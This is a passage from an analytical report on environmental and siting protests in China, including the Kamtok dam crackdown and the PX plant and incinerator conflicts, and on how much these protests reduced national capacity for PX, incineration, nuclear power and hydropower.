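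Two senior monks of Yena monastery reportedly received prison sentences of four and three years. Tibetan Review reports that one of them, the monastery's administrator Gonpo Tsering, was in intensive care because of torture in detention. The International Campaign for Tibet (2026) said in August 2026 that he was still in critical condition.

Most of this evidence comes from groups that campaign for Tibetans, and outsiders cannot easily visit the area. The BBC's *A dam ignited rare Tibetan protests. They ended in beatings and arrests* supports the central facts with sources outside activist groups. The Chinese embassy in London neither confirmed nor denied the crackdown when the BBC asked about it.

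In August 2026, the International Campaign for Tibet still described the dam as planned. Officials have made no known concession. Long waits are normal for dams of this size, so it is hard to tell from the lack of a finished dam two and a half years later whether the protest had any effect.

### Comparing the cases

| Project | Stage when people objected | Largest reported protest | What officials did | Latest known position |
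| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heshan fuel complex, 2013 | Claiming land | About 1,000 | Dropped it | Not built there; enrichment grew at inland plants |
| Lianyungang reprocessing plant, 2016 | Choosing a site | Thousands | Paused site work | French plant not built; Chinese plants in Gansu |
| Pengze reactors, from 2011 | Early construction | Petition | Beijing had already paused them | Probably cancelled |
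| Pubugou dam, 2004 | Under construction | 60,000 to 100,000 | Paused it, sent armed police, resumed | Finished |
| Nu River dams, from the early 2000s | Planned | Press and petition campaign | Paused, revived, then left out of the 2016 plan | None on the main river in August 2025 |
| Kamtok dam, 2024 | Planned | 300 or more | Arrested hundreds | Still planned in August 2026 |

The two fuel plants were near cities on the east and south coasts. The two dams where officials used force were in poor rural valleys far from any big city. The six cases vary in too many ways to establish which of these differences explains the outcomes, though comparing them supports some explanations more than others.

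Local wealth explains little about which projects stalled. Projects stalled in the Nu valley and Wangjiang county, which were poor, while residents of Hong Kong, which was rich, failed to stop Daya Bay. Money probably helps people to organise and attract attention, but others can do that on their behalf, as outside campaigners did for the Nu valley.

Distance from cities seems to matter mostly because it affects who hears about a protest. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported the marches in Heshan and Lianyungang within days. Mainland newspapers ignored Pubugou, although its crowds were many times larger. The Nu River was as remote as any of these places and had no big street protest, but journalists wrote about it for years. Publicity therefore fits the protests' outcomes better than distance does. The two are hard to separate, though, because officials can censor more easily in places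 that few reporters visit.

Of these six disputes, only Kamtok supports the argument that the authorities respond more harshly to protests by ethnic minorities. Human Rights Watch, which has a much wider record to draw on, says that they respond with particular brutality when Tibetans and other minorities protest. But the response at Pubugou, in a mostly Han county, was at least as violent as the one at Kamtok. Many people in the Nu valley belong to minorities, and Beijing dropped the dams there from its plans, but there was no minority protest to police because the campaign ran mostly through newspapers and official channels.

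The explanation that protests succeed when they have allies inside the state has better support, because it also fits Xiamen, where the national environmental regulator and the People's Daily favoured moving the PX plant. The premier was the ally in the Nu case. In Wangjiang it was a county government, which had no authority over the project but could embarrass the developer. The scholars and officials who sympathised with Kamtok apparently could neither control the dam nor embarrass its builders. But residents of Heshan and Lianyungang won without any known ally in Beijing. Their local governments could drop plants that had not yet been built.

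Comparing projects by their stage of construction is the most reliable of these comparisons. Officials abandoned or indefinitely paused projects on which little or no main construction had taken place, but work resumed at Pubugou, where Guodian was about to block the river. The PX plant in Dalian fits the same pattern, since it kept running after officials had promised to move it. Protests that start early can still fail, as at Kamtok.

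The choice of sites may also explain much of the difference in outcomes, though no study of these cases tests this. A fuel plant can go almost anywhere with solid ground and a road, and CNNC was considering half a dozen provinces, whereas a dam needs a particular gorge. When officials in Lianyungang gave way, the plant could still be built elsewhere, but giving way at Kamtok would mean losing the power station. A radiation scare can also frighten a whole region, while people downstream of a dam do not share the fears of those whose homes its reservoir would flood.

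### What support from Beijing protects

Backing from Beijing took several forms, which protected projects to very different degrees. The central government wanted a reprocessing plant but had no special need to put it in Lianyungang. At Heshan, two state companies and a province had signed up, but the project lacked higher approvals. Inclusion in a national plan evidently gave a dam less protection than being half-built. The Nu dams were in national plans in 2008 and again in 2013, but developers built none of them on the main river, partly because a premier had intervened against them.

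The Pubugou dam was committed to one site, and construction had already begun. Such projects are much harder for residents to stop, and the police response was correspondingly fierce. Kamtok may be similar, although the only evidence that Beijing will insist on that dam is the severity of the crackdown.

Support for a national programme therefore does not protect each of its sites, and much of Beijing's support for data centres is general in this way. East Data, West Computing names hubs and sets goals for a network, but most of the individual buildings could go in another county. A local leader who gave up one of them to calm a crowd would be in roughly the same position as Lianyungang's mayor. A campus that the central government had chosen by name, or that was already full of chips, would be more like the Pubugou dam.

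The nuclear cases are much weaker evidence that protest can limit the programme itself. After losing the Heshan site, China more than doubled its enrichment capacity. After losing Lianyungang as a candidate site for a reprocessing plant, it built one in Gansu that is now running, with a second complete and a third under construction.

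## How often protest stops a project, and under what conditions

Officials dropped the Heshan nuclear fuel plant one day after a march, but they sent about 10,000 armed police to the Pubugou dam. Forecasters need to know how often protests end in each of these ways and what makes officials give way. Studies comparing siting protests are better evidence of why officials give way than of how often they do, because researchers mostly chose famous cases.

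### A new kind of protest

Steinhardt and Wu's *In the Name of the Public* studies four campaigns. Those in Xiamen and Kunming opposed PX plants, the one in Panyu opposed an incinerator, and the one in Nanjing, in 2011, tried to save old trees from a new subway line. The paper draws on press reports, social media posts, and interviews conducted between 2008 and 2013 with protesters, officials, journalists, academics and environmental group staff.

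They argue that in most Chinese protests since the early 1990s, the participants usually knew one another already from their village or workplace. These protesters wanted money or redress for harm already done, and they had little help from journalists, academics or campaign groups. In the four new campaigns, by contrast, large numbers of strangers acted on behalf of a whole city, with help from well-connected people, and tried to stop a project before it was finished.

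The shift toward protesting before construction probably matters most for whether a project goes ahead. Villagers who want compensation for a poisoned field can win without closing the factory. People who object before construction are asking officials to drop a plan, which costs much less than closing a working plant.

Officials in Nanjing gave up even less. The city planned to cut down more than 600 trees. In March 2011 a few hundred people held a sit-in in front of the city library, and the next day officials agreed to change the construction plan, which saved two thirds of the trees.

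Steinhardt and Wu give three reasons why the new kind of protest appeared in the 2000s. Commercial newspapers and the internet gave people information early enough to act on it. Taking part became less risky, partly because the central government limited how much force local officials could use. Environmental groups also spread to every province. All three conditions had begun to worsen by late 2015, when the study appeared.

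The study can't explain why some protests fail, because all four campaigns it covers won some concession. It uses prominent cases to examine a new kind of protest, and notes that the large majority of the tens of thousands of protests in China each year still follow the older pattern.

### A comparison of ten conflicts

Li, Koppenjan and Verweij compared ten of the most heavily reported conflicts over PX plants and incinerators between 2007 and 2013, including ones where protest failed. They used news reports, official documents and 32 interviews. Officials changed their decision in seven of the ten cases, moving five projects and cancelling two.

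The researchers used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding patterns in a small number of cases. For each case, they recorded whether the protest drew more than 5,000 people, whether anyone was hurt, whether the project was still at an early stage, and whether the central government publicly supported the project after the protest. They then looked for combinations of these yes-or-no answers that always went with the same outcome. A condition is necessary if the outcome never happens without it, and a combination is sufficient if the outcome always follows.

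| Project | Stage | Largest protest | Central government's position | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiamen PX | Construction just begun | 8,000–10,000 | Opposed | Moved |
| Ningbo PX | Planned | 1,000, violent | Silent | Cancelled |
| Dalian PX | Running | 12,000 | Supported | Continued |
| Kunming PX | Planned, with large sums already invested | 2,000 | Supported | Continued |
| Pengzhou PX | Nearly ready to run | None (officials prevented it) | Supported | Continued |
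| Panyu incinerator | Planned | 500 | Silent | Moved |
| Liulitun incinerator, Beijing | Planned | 1,000 | Opposed | Moved |
| Tianjingwa incinerator, Nanjing | Planned | 100 | Divided | Moved |
| Songjiang incinerator, Shanghai | Planned | 600 | Silent | Moved |
| Wuxi incinerator | Trial operation | 10,000, violent | Silent | Cancelled |

All three projects with central government support continued, and officials moved or cancelled all seven without it. Li et al. were reluctant to rely on such a simple rule. They put more weight on the combination of an early stage and no central support, which accounts for six of the seven reversals.

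The exception is Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, where the incinerator was already in trial operation when about 10,000 people protested in 2011. Officials promised a temporary halt. When residents gathered again later, officials sent in about 4,000 riot police, and the confrontation was very violent. The researchers list the plant as cancelled and think officials accepted the expense of cancelling it because restarting it might have made the violence a national issue.

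The ten cases cannot show whether Beijing's position or the stage of the project matters more, because the two nearly always went together. All six early projects lacked central support, and three of the four late ones had it. Only Wuxi, which was late and unsupported, separates the two. Kunming would be a second such case if it were classed as early rather than late, which would be reasonable because construction had not started when people protested. Both cases suggest that Beijing's position matters more, but two cases are weak evidence.

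Beijing's wishes are also hard to determine. The researchers counted silence as a lack of support, although they admit that local officials may take it as approval. They also recorded Beijing's position after the protest, when the outcome may already have influenced it. Ningbo, for example, dropped its plant within a week, and after that no ministry had reason to defend it.

Studies disagree even about which protests failed. Steinhardt and Wu treat the Kunming campaign as a success because the mayor promised a full public consultation and the environment ministry put the project on hold. Li et al. treat it as a failure because officials later resumed planning. Counting promises as successes will give a higher success rate than counting only plants that were stopped.

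Li, Koppenjan and Homburg (2017), in *Governing environmental conflicts*, compared ten urban protests with a different method, looking for what cases with the same outcome had in common and how cases with different outcomes differed. They found that officials' strategies depended on the position of higher levels of government, the cost of changing the project, and the threat that the protest posed. Their finding supports the first comparison but probably adds little independent evidence, since many of the cases are likely to be the same.

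### How well established each condition is

The best-established condition for success is that construction is at an early stage. In the comparison of ten conflicts, officials reversed all six early projects but only one of the four late ones. The nuclear plants and dams mostly followed the same pattern, except for Kamtok. In 2009, Kemberling and Roberts found a similar pattern in Louisiana, where residents had more success against proposed facilities than existing ones. According to Li and co-authors' summary, Yongshun Cai's *Collective Resistance in China* (2010) found that residents are most likely to succeed when their demands cost local governments little.

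Disagreement among officials helps residents, but they can win without it. Central bodies opposed the project or disagreed about it in only three of the seven reversals. In the other four, Beijing did not defend the project in public. So residents may need Beijing only to stay silent, which is easier to get than its help. Disagreement among officials may still matter for very large investments. In 2009 Guangdong's Party chief said the province would move a planned $5 billion refinery because of opposition from both the community and officials, according to Facts and Details' *Environmental Protests in China*, a compilation of news reports.

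Cai found in earlier research that protest size was one of the strongest influences on local governments. Among the ten conflicts, however, officials gave way in two of the three largest protests and five of the seven smaller ones, almost the same rate.

The two findings are compatible, because the ten conflicts were all unusually large or well known. Steinhardt and Wu cite official figures showing that the average protest in 2003 had 51 participants and that only 12% had more than 100. Every protest in the ten conflicts had at least 100. Turnout probably matters a great deal in getting officials to take a protest seriously, but less once several hundred people have gathered. Lang and Xu (2013) found that small protests against incinerators could also succeed with the help of journalists, environmental groups or experts.

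The effect of press attention is harder to assess because researchers learned of nearly all the protests they have compared from newspapers. Without a group of similar protests that the press ignored, nobody can say how much coverage contributed to the outcomes. The contrast between Pubugou and the Nu River suggests that it helps.

The least tested condition is an investor whom officials can easily replace, since neither comparison of ten conflicts included it. This plausibly makes a project easier to stop, because a city with other companies waiting loses less by turning one away. Two protests in the summer of 2012 show how difficult this is to confirm.

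### Shifang and Qidong

Shifang, a city in Sichuan, was planning a $1.6 billion copper and molybdenum refinery. Officials said the city needed it to help rebuild the economy after the 2008 earthquake. In early July 2012, thousands of people, including high school students, protested. Police used tear gas and batons, and a hospital treated more than 30 people, some of them police officers.

The city first said it would delay the refinery and educate residents about it. It then scrapped the project, according to Facts and Details. Police took away 27 people, formally detained six of them, and gave anyone who had used phones or the internet to organise protests three days to surrender. Cai calls this kind of response, in which officials meet the demand and punish some of the people who made it, "compromise with discipline".

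Later that month, residents of Qidong, a port near Shanghai, marched against a pipeline that would carry waste water from a paper factory to the sea. About 1,000 people took part, and some occupied a government office, smashed computers and badly beat two police officers. Officials said they had abandoned the pipeline, though the Associated Press reported that they had dropped it "at least temporarily". The factory, which the Japanese company Oji Paper runs, resumed production within days.

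In Qidong, officials gave up the pipeline and kept the factory, which fits the idea that they protect investors who would be hard to replace. Shifang does not fit, because officials there gave up an investment that they said the city badly needed. Officials may instead look for the smallest concession that will end the protest, which would better explain both cases. In Qidong they could drop the pipeline alone, but the people of Shifang objected to the refinery itself.

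Both protests came a few months before the Communist Party's 18th Congress in November 2012, which chose new national leaders. Asia Society's *How Will China's New Leaders Approach Rising Tide of Environmental Protests* argued that local governments wanted calm above all else then and might restart the projects later. The timing may have helped the protesters, but officials also dropped the Heshan plant in 2013 and shelved the Maoming plant in 2014, when no congress was near.

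The approaching congress did not guarantee a concession either. In October 2012 at least 1,000 people protested in Yinggehai, a town on the southern island of Hainan, after work restarted on a coal-fired power plant that earlier protests had halted. Police fired tear gas and detained dozens of people.

### Why famous cases mislead

Seven reversals in ten conflicts is a very high rate, and few people who study Chinese protest would apply it to all siting protests. Researchers heard about these ten because they were large, near big cities or successful. Li and colleagues left out a 2013 dispute over a PX plant in Jiujiang for lack of information, and that project went ahead. The sample of 11 incinerator conflicts that Johnson and colleagues documented, seven of which ended in reversals, has the same bias.

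An invented example shows how much press reports could overstate the success rate. Suppose newspapers report ten siting protests and officials reverse six of the projects, so the success rate seems to be 60%. If another 90 protests went unreported and five of them led to reversals, the real rate would be 11 in 100, or 11%.

Each rate is correct for the protests it describes, but applying it to a different group gives the wrong number of reversals. Ten reported protests at 60% give six reversals, and all 100 protests at 11% give 11. A forecaster who applied the 60% rate to all 100 would predict 60 reversals, more than five times the actual number. One who counted only the reported protests would miss five of the 11 reversals.

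Nobody knows the real numbers. Unreported protests could lead to reversals more often than in the example, because officials can drop a plan after receiving a petition and never announce why. They could also lead to them less often, because officials can easily ignore a small village that nobody writes about.

Relying on famous cases can also make a condition such as size seem unimportant. If nearly every protest that reaches the newspapers is large, comparing those protests will not show that most small ones fail. The conditions that distinguish the Xiamen protest from the Dalian one may be quite different from those that distinguish either from an unrecorded village protest.

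### What protest counts add

A count that included the protests newspapers ignored would solve much of this problem. The closest thing to one is the China Dissent Monitor, a database run by the American pro-democracy organisation Freedom House. Since June 2022, its staff have collected reports of protests from news stories, civil society groups and Chinese social media.

The first issue of Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2022* (2022) listed 668 events from June to September 2022. *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) reports 5,343 events in 2025, up from 3,704 in 2024. The total had reached 16,845 by the end of September 2026, according to 吳's *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (2026), an article for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

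Environmental protests are hard to pick out of these totals because Freedom House, in its 2026 reports, groups protests by who led them and gives no share for environmental causes. Between April and June, homeowners led 36% of protests, workers 24% and rural residents 18%. Most of the homeowners' protests were about property management companies, unfinished flats or other disputes with developers.

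About three quarters of the events in the Monitor's first two years involved economic demands, such as for unpaid wages, according to Freedom House. Unless many of those protests were also about pollution, environmental protests must be well under a quarter of the total.

Environmental protests are far more common among the largest protests than among protests overall. According to Steinhardt and Wu, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, found that pollution set off half of the mass incidents with at least 10,000 participants between 2000 and 2013. This helps explain why siting protests are so prominent in research on Chinese unrest, even though most protesters want wages, homes or compensation.

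Of the protests the Monitor counts regularly, land disputes are the closest to siting protests. 吳 reports that the Monitor has recorded more than 1,100 protests against land seizure and forced relocation since June 2022, and that the number rose about fivefold between 2023 and 2025. Some protesters wanted to stop officials from taking land, while others wanted better compensation. The rise suggests that many people still resist when officials take land for new projects, though the figures do not show what officials planned to build.

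### How often officials repress or concede

Freedom House recorded repression in more than a third of its first 6,400 events, which cover roughly the two years to mid-2024. It recorded concessions in 218, or about 3.4%. The concessions included wage payments, official investigations and sometimes just a response from a company, so protesters got what they wanted in a smaller share of events.

Freedom House thinks it undercounts concessions, because officials and companies often make them after the crowd has gone home and don't announce them. Police usually act while people are filming, so the figure for police action is more complete. The 3.4% is also a poor estimate for siting protests, because most of the events were about other issues.

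Estimates of repression vary widely too. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026) compares two sources for the two years to October 2025. The Home Office counted 1,086 group demonstrations in the Freedom House database and found some form of repression in 449 (41%). The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data Project recorded 2,560 protests in China, and the authorities intervened or used excessive force in 121 of them (just under 5%).

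Much of this gap probably comes from definitions. In the Freedom House data, the most common form of repression was monitoring, which can mean police standing nearby and watching. The two projects also count different kinds of events. A forecaster could therefore find a source for the view that officials repress nearly half of all protests, or that they hardly ever do.

Censorship limits all of these counts. Kevin Slaten, who leads research for the Monitor, said in Freedom House's *Q&A* that posts about a protest can disappear within minutes, and that ethnic minorities and activists are poorly represented on Chinese social media because the authorities watch them closely. The Monitor does record some protests by these groups, such as the one against the Kamtok dam (Freedom House, *China Dissent Monitor*, 2024).

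The database went offline for part of 2025 after the US government cut foreign aid, and short-term funding brought it back.

### Whether reversals became rarer after 2016

More than ten well-documented reversals took place from Xiamen in 2007 to Lianyungang in 2016. Later examples, such as Wuhan's suspension of the Yangluo incinerator in 2019, are scarce. This could mean that officials stopped giving way, that people stopped protesting against new facilities, or that outsiders stopped hearing about such cases.

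Outsiders certainly hear about fewer protests than they used to. The decline in known cases began around the time police detained Lu Yuyu, who had been recording protests across the country. In October 2016, state security officers in Changsha, Hunan province, detained the founder of an environmental group for ten days after the founder had collected soil and rice samples around a polluted lake, according to Dui Hua's *Environmental Activism from Above and Below*. People like these had supplied much of what researchers knew. The comparative studies also don't cover recent years, because the ten conflicts all date from 2013 or earlier and Steinhardt and Wu finished their work in 2015.

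Censorship can sharply reduce the number of protests that are recorded. In February 2026 the internet regulator told social media companies to remove or hide posts that stir up "negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half from March to June compared with the year before the campaign. The Monitor's count for April to June was 45% lower than a year earlier, and Freedom House thinks censorship probably explains much of the fall. If a few months of stricter censorship can hide that many protests, a decade of tighter control could hide many siting disputes.

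But censorship probably can't explain why the largest siting protests have disappeared, because news of big crowds still gets out. In August 2025 thousands of people protested in Jiangyou, in Sichuan, over officials' weak response to the violent bullying of a schoolgirl. In June 2026 a protest over cruelty to animals lasted four days in Chongqing, a large city in the southwest. Freedom House has recorded at least 30 cases since 2024 in which hundreds of people protested over harm to a person or animal. If 10,000 people had marched against a chemical plant in a major city in recent years, outsiders would probably know.

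Big siting protests like Xiamen's therefore probably did become rarer, as did the public reversals they produced. Fear is only part of the reason, because people in Jiangyou and Chongqing protested despite the risk, and police cracked down on both protests. Those protests arose from sudden anger, whereas a siting campaign usually takes weeks of meetings, leaflets and online discussion, which give the police time to find the organisers. Officials may also have screened out more of the sites likely to provoke protest, and many cities already have all the incinerators they need.

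Too few large siting protests are known since 2016 to calculate how often officials give way, so the evidence doesn't show that they have become less willing to. Two of the known cases, Yangluo and Kamtok, had opposite outcomes, but like the earlier cases they differ in location and in how easily the project could be moved.

Officials did make one very large concession in this period, on a different issue. Freedom House recorded 216 protests in 2022 against the zero-Covid policy of strict lockdowns, peaking in late November. About a week later, the national health authorities effectively ended the policy, which Xi Jinping had personally championed. Protest was probably not the only cause, since the policy was also expensive and failing to stop the virus. Still, it is hard to argue that Chinese leaders had stopped responding to unrest by then.

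Quiet reversals are the hardest to count, so the number of famous victories is a poor guide to how many projects residents still stop or move. Public reversals have become rarer, but residents could be affecting more sites if officials have screened out more contentious projects since 2016.

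## What the reversals did to national capacity

Officials can reverse a project without reducing national capacity if companies build as much elsewhere. PX is the best test of whether reversals reduce national capacity, because protests stopped several PX plants and industry analysts have tracked the country's PX capacity for two decades.

### PX capacity and imports since 2006

China could make just over 3 million tonnes of PX a year shortly before the Xiamen protest, according to CCR's *PX Is in Short Supply* (2007). By 2025 it could make 44.2 million, almost 15 times as much, according to 金融界's *华创证券：PX和纯苯供给扩张趋缓 地缘扰动不改修复逻辑* (2026), a summary of research by the brokerage Huachuang Securities. Capacity grew very unevenly. In the table, import share means net imports divided by consumption.

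| Year | Capacity (million tonnes a year) | Import share | Large PX protests since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 3.0 | 38% | None |
| 2007 | — | 42% | Xiamen |
| 2008 | 3.6 | 48% | None |
| 2009 | 7.1 | 41% | None |
| 2010 | 8.1 | 33% | None |
| 2011 | 8.2 | 39% | Dalian |
| 2012 | 8.0 | 44% | Ningbo |
| 2013 | 11.1 | 54% | Kunming |
| 2016 | 13.7 | 57% | Maoming, Jinshan |
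| 2018 | 13.8 | About 60% | None |
| 2020 | 25.6 | — | None |
| 2022 | 36.8 | 30% | None |
| 2023 | 42.8 | — | None |
| 2025 | 44.2 | 20% | None |

The small dip in 2012 comes from a change of source. No plant closed.

The Xiamen protest did not slow the industry. PX capacity nearly doubled in 2009 alone, according to *China to Accelerate PX Capacity Expansion* (Hu, 2013), though companies had presumably started most of the plants that opened that year before the protest. Hu works for a state chemical information centre and wrote most of the reviews used for the figures up to 2016.

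Capacity growth slowed later, and no company opened a new PX unit between January 2011 and October 2012. From 2010 to 2018 capacity grew by about 7% a year while consumption grew by about 13%, so the import share rose from a third to about 60%. Five of the six large protests happened in these years, which fits the idea that protest held the industry back.

Capacity recovered suddenly in 2019, when companies added 8.3 million tonnes, more than the whole country had in 2010, according to Mi and Fu (2023), who work for a subsidiary of the state oil company PetroChina. Capacity tripled between 2018 and 2023. By 2025 imports met only 20% of demand, according to 东方财富网's *PX下游利润尚可 需求有望提升* (2026). S&P Global's *China's PX import appetite set to rise through 2026 despite upcoming expansions* (2026) reports that China still imported 9.6 million tonnes that year. This was more than in 2013, but demand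 had nearly tripled since then.

### Why growth slowed

In Xinhua's *China faces PX shortage in 2014* (2014), a researcher at Sinopec's economics institute attributed falling self-sufficiency in PX to growing public environmental awareness and poor communication about planned plants. Hu (2014) also wrote in *Huge Shortfall in China's PX Output Needs to Be Narrowed* that environmental worries had inhibited expansion.

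These accounts deserve some suspicion. Sinopec had lost its Ningbo project to a protest and had an interest in blaming residents. Xinhua also reported that protests had shut down the projects in Xiamen, Dalian and Kunming, but the owner of the Dalian plant had doubled the plant's capacity after officials promised to move it. Hu lists the plant at 700,000 tonnes a year in 2012 and 1.4 million in 2014.

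South Korea's expansion is better evidence that something in China was holding companies back. South Korean producers sold to the same Chinese polyester industry, and Hu expected them to nearly double their capacity between 2012 and 2015, from 5.5 to 10.6 million tonnes. Weak demand or poor profits therefore cannot explain why Chinese companies built so little. But protest was only one of several obstacles that Chinese companies faced and South Korean ones did not.

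The most important of the others was probably access to raw material. Companies make PX from naphtha, a product of oil refining, and in 2012 three state oil companies owned 82.5% of China's PX capacity. Hu wrote that other companies found it very hard to enter refining because of the monopoly over raw materials. Big PX units also had to wait for the refineries they were attached to, which often ran late.

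Existing plants also ran well below capacity. A million-tonne unit in Urumqi, in the far northwest, ran at a very low rate because it was short of raw material and far from its customers (Hu, 2012, *P-xylene Supply Was Tighter in China in 2011*). In 2016 the country's plants ran at 68% of capacity (Hu, 2017, *PX Capacity Soon to Be in Surplus*). At 90% they would have made 3 million tonnes more, enough to replace about a quarter of that year's imports.

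Technology licences are a weaker explanation, because Chinese companies could buy foreign ones all along. Until 2013, when Sinopec started a plant that used its own process, they mostly relied on technology from UOP, an American company, and Axens, a French one. UOP's technology alone accounted for about three quarters of capacity in 2012.

Fast growth in demand also raised the import share. In 2002 the government moved plants that turn PX into PTA from the restricted to the encouraged list for foreign investment. PX consumption then grew by about 21% a year until 2011, a rate domestic producers would have struggled to match even without protests.

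### Why growth recovered

Private companies led the recovery. They owned 66.3% of capacity by 2022, Mi and Fu report. Many were polyester makers that had bought PX from others and now wanted to make their own. Once China was making enough PTA in 2016, they wanted to earn profits at every stage of production, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Can China achieve self-sufficiency in paraxylene?* Beijing had also begun to let independent refiners import crude oil in 2015, which eased the old problem of obtaining raw material.

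Cheap oil and the shortage made investment in new plants attractive. Hu reports that naphtha cost only $300 to $400 a tonne for most of 2016 and that profits rose. *PX* (Du, 2019), a review by a Sinopec strategist, estimates that producers earned a gross margin of about 3,600 yuan a tonne in 2018, up by a quarter in a year. Argus (2025) reports that the gap between PX and naphtha prices fell from $462 a tonne in 2018 to $283 in 2024, after the new plants had opened. If protest helped to cause the shortage, it also helped to raise the profits that paid for the plants that ended it.

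Government policy also encouraged expansion. Richardson, an analyst at the market information company ICIS, traces the goal of self-sufficiency in PX to 2014. Rhodium Group's *Global Impacts of China's Chemicals Buildout* (2026) finds that the wider drive for self-sufficiency in chemicals expanded capacity so far beyond demand that it damaged the industry's profits.

Forecasters both underestimated and overestimated the recovery. In 2017 Hu expected capacity to exceed 35 million tonnes by 2025, and it reached 44 million. Richardson expected imports to fall to 6.6 million tonnes in 2021, but they were about 12.6 million.

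### Planned plants that never opened

Hu's 2014 review lists 17 PX projects that companies were planning or building. Guohai Securities' *石油芳烃行业报告* (2024) lists every Chinese PX plant at the end of 2023, so comparing the two shows which projects survived.

The two projects that had drawn large protests, in Kunming and Maoming, had not opened. Of the 15 projects without a large protest, six had opened, one was under construction and eight had added little or no capacity. Companies that announce PX plants in China often fail to build them, even without a large protest. The six that did open together had 11.1 million tonnes of capacity, compared with the 6.5 million planned.

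The 2023 list also shows no new PX plant in Shanghai after the Jinshan protest, and the city's existing plant was almost exactly the same size as in 2013.

A rough estimate of the capacity lost to protest starts with the Kunming and Maoming plants, which together would have made 1.25 million tonnes a year. The sizes of the plants stopped in Ningbo and Jinshan are less clear. This estimate assumes 600,000 tonnes a year each, the smallest new plant that the NDRC allowed from 2015, according to Argus' *China issues petchem development guidelines* (2015). The four plants would then have added 2.45 million tonnes a year, so China's capacity in 2018 would have been about 15% lower than it could have been. By 2025 the loss would be about 5%, even if no company had built anything to replace them.

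That estimate assumes that all four plants would otherwise have opened. If each had the same chance of opening as the 15 projects without a large protest, 40% of which opened, the expected loss is about 1 million tonnes, or 7% of capacity in 2018.

Protest may also have discouraged companies from proposing plants and officials from approving them. An upper limit on its effect comes from assuming that it caused the whole slowdown. In 2010 China made two thirds of the PX it used. To do the same in 2018, at that year's operating rate, it would have needed about 22.6 million tonnes of capacity, 8.8 million more than it had. On that assumption, protest cut 2018 capacity by 39%.

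The four stopped plants account for between a tenth and just over a quarter of the 8.8-million-tonne shortfall. Fear of protest must have added to it, but access to raw material and the speed of demand growth also explain a good deal. Protest probably caused less than half of the shortfall, though nobody has measured how many plants companies never proposed for fear of protest.

### Where the new PX plants went

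According to the two lists, capacity grew by 31.7 million tonnes between the end of 2013 and the end of 2023, and about 91% of the growth was in coastal cities and counties. Two private complexes on islands, Zhejiang Petrochemical's near Zhoushan and Hengli's on Changxing Island in Dalian, account for 45% of the growth.

Much of this followed a national plan. The government designated seven coastal petrochemical bases. Industrial Info Resources' *China's Petrochemical Industrial Park Promotes the Connection of Upstream and Downstream Industrial* lists them as Changxing Island, Caofeidian, Lianyungang, Caojing, Ningbo, Huizhou and Gulei. About 41% of the new capacity went to these bases, or 69% if Zhoushan, which is next to Ningbo, counts as part of the Ningbo base.

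Protest may have influenced this map. Almost all the campaigns against PX took place in large cities, as Shan notes, so a plant on an island avoids the people most likely to march. Current approval rules also require new PX plants to fit the national plan, be in an industrial park and be as far as possible from homes. But refineries that run on imported oil need deep ports, and companies would probably have built most of them on the coast even without the protests.

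Some cities that had protests ended up with far more PX capacity. Dalian had 5.9 million tonnes by about 2021, according to Changxing Island's development zone committee (2022), more than any other Chinese city and over eight times as much as when residents marched in 2011. Of this, 4.5 million tonnes was on the island. Zhejiang, Ningbo's province, roughly tripled its capacity to 6.4 million tonnes between 2015 and 2020, according to its petrochemical plan for 2021–25.

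Officials moved only one plant, Xiamen's, to another city. It was due to open in 2008, according to *中国PX项目为何风波不断* (2014), an article in a Chinese science journal. The company began building in Zhangzhou in May 2009 and first ran the new plant in August 2013, five years late but with twice the planned capacity. After the second explosion there, the plant closed again, and it was still offline in 2018. Du calls its closure the main reason for that year's shortage, but this exaggerates its importance, since its capacity of 1.6 million tonnes equalled only about a tenth of imports.

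### Waste incineration

Protests against incinerators were more common than those against PX plants, but the national figures show only a short delay. The table gives rounded official figures for cities and county towns, next to the targets in the government's five-year waste plans.

| Year | Capacity (tonnes a day) | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 33,000 (cities only) | — |
| 2010 | 90,000 | — |
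| 2015 | 235,000 | 307,000 |
| 2020 | 580,000 | 591,000 |
| 2024 | More than 1 million | 800,000 by 2025 |

China missed its 2015 target for waste incineration capacity by almost a quarter and probably reached that level in about 2017. It narrowly missed the 2020 target and passed the 2025 one early. Whatever harm the protests of the early 2010s did, they left no lasting shortage of incinerators, since plants were competing for rubbish by 2026.

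Protest is a plausible cause of the missed target, since the disputes in Panyu, Asuwei and Yuhang all took place before 2015. But the target was also very ambitious, requiring capacity to more than triple in five years. Subsidies explain much of the later growth. In 2012 the central government guaranteed incinerators 0.65 yuan for each kilowatt-hour they generated, up to a limit, and the plants built in response took several years to complete. Cities were also running out of land for landfills.

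### Nuclear power and hydropower

China had about 11 gigawatts of nuclear power at the end of 2010 and about 50 at the end of 2020, short of its target of 58. It had about 60 at the end of 2024, too few to reach its 2025 target of 70.

The three inland power stations that stalled after Fukushima, at Pengze and at sites in Hunan and Hubei, were each planned to have four reactors of about 1.25 gigawatts. Their 15 gigawatts would have been enough to meet both targets. The Wangjiang petitioners had little to do with the projects stalling. Besides the accident itself, officials worried about cooling water in dry years and about contaminating rivers that supply millions of people.

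Delays with a new reactor design slowed the coastal programme too. The first American-designed AP1000, a model China had also chosen for its inland sites, took nine years to build at Sanmen in Zhejiang and started up in 2018. The government approved almost no new reactors from 2016 to 2018 while it waited for the Sanmen reactor.

Hydropower capacity grew from about 216 gigawatts in 2010 to about 370 in 2020, including plants that store power by pumping water uphill. The 13 dams planned for the Nu River would have added about 21 gigawatts, or 6% of the 2020 total. A public campaign was probably an important cause of this loss, which is the largest such loss in any of these industries and has lasted more than 20 years.

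The electricity surplus and the risk of earthquakes and landslides in the valley also helped keep the Nu dams unbuilt. Meanwhile, companies finished two giant dams on the upper Yangtze, Wudongde and Baihetan, with a combined capacity of 26 gigawatts. Companies had planned both before the Nu dams disappeared from the national plan, so the two were not replacements, but hydropower still grew without the Nu.

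### How much capacity came back, and how late

Forecasters need to know how much of the blocked capacity companies rebuild and how long that takes. The answer depends on whether they look at individual projects or the whole industry.

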